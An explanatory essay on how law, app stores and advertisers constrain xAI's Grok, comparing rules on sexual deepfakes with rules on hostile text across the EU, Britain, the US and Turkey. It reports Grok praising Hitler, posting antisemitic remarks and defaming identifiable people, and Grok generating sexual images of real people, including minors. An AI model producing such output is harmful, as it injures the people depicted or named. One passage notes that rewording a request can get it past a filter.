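A newer European rule applies to the maker of an image generator even if nobody posts the result. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the agreement lawmakers reached in May bars companies from selling systems whose purpose is to make such images, or systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to those who use these systems to make the images.

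The second part matters most for Grok. xAI can say that Grok Imagine has many legitimate uses and that undressing strangers is not its purpose, but it would still need reasonable safeguards. That requirement comes close to a legal content floor. Breaches carry the AI Act's highest penalties, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Courts and regulators have yet to decide what counts as reasonable. A filter that blocks nine requests in ten might qualify, but it might not if users can get the tenth through just by rewording it. It is also unclear what "intimate" covers. Many of the January images showed people in bikinis rather than nude, and a company could argue that a bikini picture is neither sexual nor intimate, regardless of why someone requested it.

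The ban may also have the least effect where the incentives to obey are weakest. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight appeared in images that were still online. For 22, they found pages with a link to an undressing tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. They argue that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based offshore, and they want the ban to cover gateway pages that link to these tools and the misuse of models that anyone can download. They also note that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas American and British rules now allow 48 hours.

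None of this applies to a racist tirade. The EU has no equivalent rule that an assistant must have reasonable safeguards against insulting people.

### ChatGPT under the same law as X

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the service had 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI must now assess each year how ChatGPT might spread illegal content or harm minors, elections, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

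This might discourage OpenAI from loosening its limits, though it is too early to see any effect. The Commission did not designate the standalone Grok app at the same time. Even counting people who use Grok on X, Grok would cross the threshold only if almost two fifths of its 117 million monthly users were in the EU. Venice and Gab are far below that threshold. A rule based on size makes sense for limiting total harm, but it puts the heaviest duties on the company with the firmer written floor and leaves small permissive sellers alone.

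### Why American law reaches less far

xAI is an American company, and the First Amendment prevents the government from banning speech merely because it is hateful. Nate Persily told the Washington Post in July 2025 that a broad limit on hateful but legal output from AI tools would violate that protection. Congress therefore could not simply require Grok to keep a floor against antisemitism. xAI can choose to, and customers can press it to.

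Persily thought defamation claims had better prospects. Defamation requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, which rules out most of what Grok posted on 8 July. "Hitler, no question" is an appalling opinion, and a remark about Jews in general does not identify anyone who could sue. The woman whom Grok wrongly identified as Cindy Steinberg would have a better case, because Grok posted that she had celebrated children's deaths. Perhaps Grok's most plainly defamatory statement is its August 2026 claim that Musk watches child pornography, but Musk is very unlikely to sue his own company.

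Defamation claims over chatbot output are hard to win even when the output is clearly false. In 2023 ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. That reasoning is less helpful to a company that runs a public reply bot, since strangers read the bot's answers without having accepted any warning. Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, may not protect a company whose own model wrote the words, though that is still an open question.

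Persily also suggested laws requiring independent oversight of training data and regular tests of what models produce. These laws would not ban any opinion, but they could also face constitutional challenges. In 2024, after X sued, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social networks to report how they defined and moderated hate speech.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The law covers only images showing nudity or sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't apply to most bikini pictures. In January, 35 state attorneys general also called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes.

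The main lawsuits by people outside the company all concern images.

| Who is suing xAI | Filed | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | New York, January 2026 | Users made sexual images of her, one from a childhood photograph |
| Three teenagers from Tennessee, later joined by others | California, March 2026 | A user turned their pictures into child sexual abuse images; they want damages and an order to stop it |
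| The city of Baltimore | March 2026 | xAI broke consumer protection law |
| Jess Asato, a British MP | Britain, June 2026 | xAI misused her private information |

None of these cases appears to have reached a judgment. The American plaintiffs are testing whether a court will treat a generator without adequate safeguards as a badly designed product. If one does, xAI could owe damages for generating an image, even before anyone shares it. Vergnolle also cites September press reports of a further accusation, that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Losing any of these cases could change Grok, because damages would make it more expensive to leave a floor out, but so far the cases have mostly added legal bills.

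### App stores, advertisers and business buyers

Apple may have had more immediate leverage than any regulator. In January 2026 three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and campaigners did the same a few days later. Neither company removed them. But in April NBC News reported on a letter in which Apple told the senators that it had privately asked both developers to improve their moderation. Apple said X largely fixed its problems while Grok did not, so it rejected an update to Grok and warned that it could remove the app. It later approved a revised version.

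If that account is right, Apple got changes to the standalone app, which Ofcom said it could not investigate for creating illegal images. The changes were limited, since reporters were still finding sexual deepfakes made with Grok in June. Apple also had a reason to tell senators it had been tougher than it appeared publicly.

Apple's written rules also cover hostile text. They prohibit discriminatory or "mean-spirited" material, particularly if the app is likely to humiliate a person or group. Nobody has reported a threat to remove Grok over its praise of Hitler, and the app carried Bad Rudi a week later. Stores have enforced such rules against smaller companies. Google removed the social network Gab in 2017 for hate speech. Apple removed Parler, another social network, in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and readmitted it that spring with stricter moderation. Parler then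 hid posts it classed as hateful from iPhone users but left them visible elsewhere. A store can evidently create a content floor, though perhaps only in the copy of the product it distributes.

**Advertisers** have less influence over an assistant funded mainly by subscriptions. They matter more to X, where the reply bot posts. Apple, Disney, IBM and others stopped advertising there in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and he publicly swore at them in response. X later sued an advertising industry group and several of its members, accusing them of organising a boycott. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of two big advertising firms on condition that they not steer clients away from publishers over politics. Individual companies can still leave, but coordinating has become riskier, and no large advertiser appears to have publicly quit X because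 of what Grok wrote.

Business buyers can insist on restraint in the product they install, and xAI has reason to provide it. But those buyers have much less interest in what Bad Rudi does on other people's phones. The federal government hesitated briefly after the Hitler posts, but it is not known to have made any demands about the public bot.

### Firmer on images than on words

| Outside constraint | Sexual images of real people | Hostile text |
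|---|---|---|
| National blocks | Three countries restored Grok after promises of new safeguards | Turkey hid about 50 posts; no known change to the bot |
| British law | A crime to create, request or share intimate ones; X still under investigation | Covers illegal hate only, mostly after somebody reports it |
| EU law | Safeguards compulsory since 2 December 2026 | Covers only text that is illegal in a member state, mainly on large platforms |
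| American law | A crime to publish nude ones; several lawsuits pending | Mostly protected, except for defamation and a few other categories |
| App stores | Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok | Rules exist; no known threat over Grok's text |
| Advertisers and business buyers | No documented change to the limits | Pressure mainly on business products |

Fake nudes are more tightly constrained than hostile text partly because the harm is different. A fake nude has an identifiable victim who plainly did not agree to it, and lawmakers can ban it without deciding which opinions are acceptable. Filters also catch nudity more reliably than insults. The weaker constraints on text are partly deliberate, and many people who hated what Grok wrote in July 2025 would not want a government to have the power to forbid it.

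### When the target is a ruler

Turkey's criminal code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, compared with three months to two years for insulting an ordinary person. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that this special protection for a head of state violates freedom of expression. Prosecutors have nevertheless used the law against thousands of people, many for social media posts.

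Some of Grok's posts about Erdoğan were crude abuse, so they fit the definition of hostile output just as the posts about Tusk do. A government that wanted to suppress criticism could therefore claim to be enforcing a content floor, and sometimes the claim would be accurate. Poland's complaint raises a milder version of the problem, since a minister was objecting to insults aimed partly at his own prime minister. But the minister took the complaint to a body that Poland does not control, under a law that also protects other people.

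One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a private citizen would get the same protection. They would under the British offence of creating intimate images and the EU's ban, but not under Turkey's law on insulting the president. Denying politicians all protection would be a poor answer, given how many women in the European Parliament Shultz and colleagues found linked to deepfake pornography.

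A neutrally worded law can still serve the powerful if officials enforce it selectively. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the Take It Down Act himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. Civil liberties groups had already warned that its 48-hour removal deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful satire to be safe.

The form of a constraint matters as much as its wording. Turkey blocked particular posts inside Turkey, which didn't stop Grok from insulting other people but left people elsewhere free to read and repeat the jokes. If Turkey had been able to make xAI train Grok never to mock Erdoğan, the rule would probably have applied to users in every country. The measures most likely to change an assistant are therefore also the most useful to a censor. That includes measures taken by private companies. In September 2021, under pressure from the Russian government,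 Apple and Google removed an app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny on the first day of voting in a parliamentary election.
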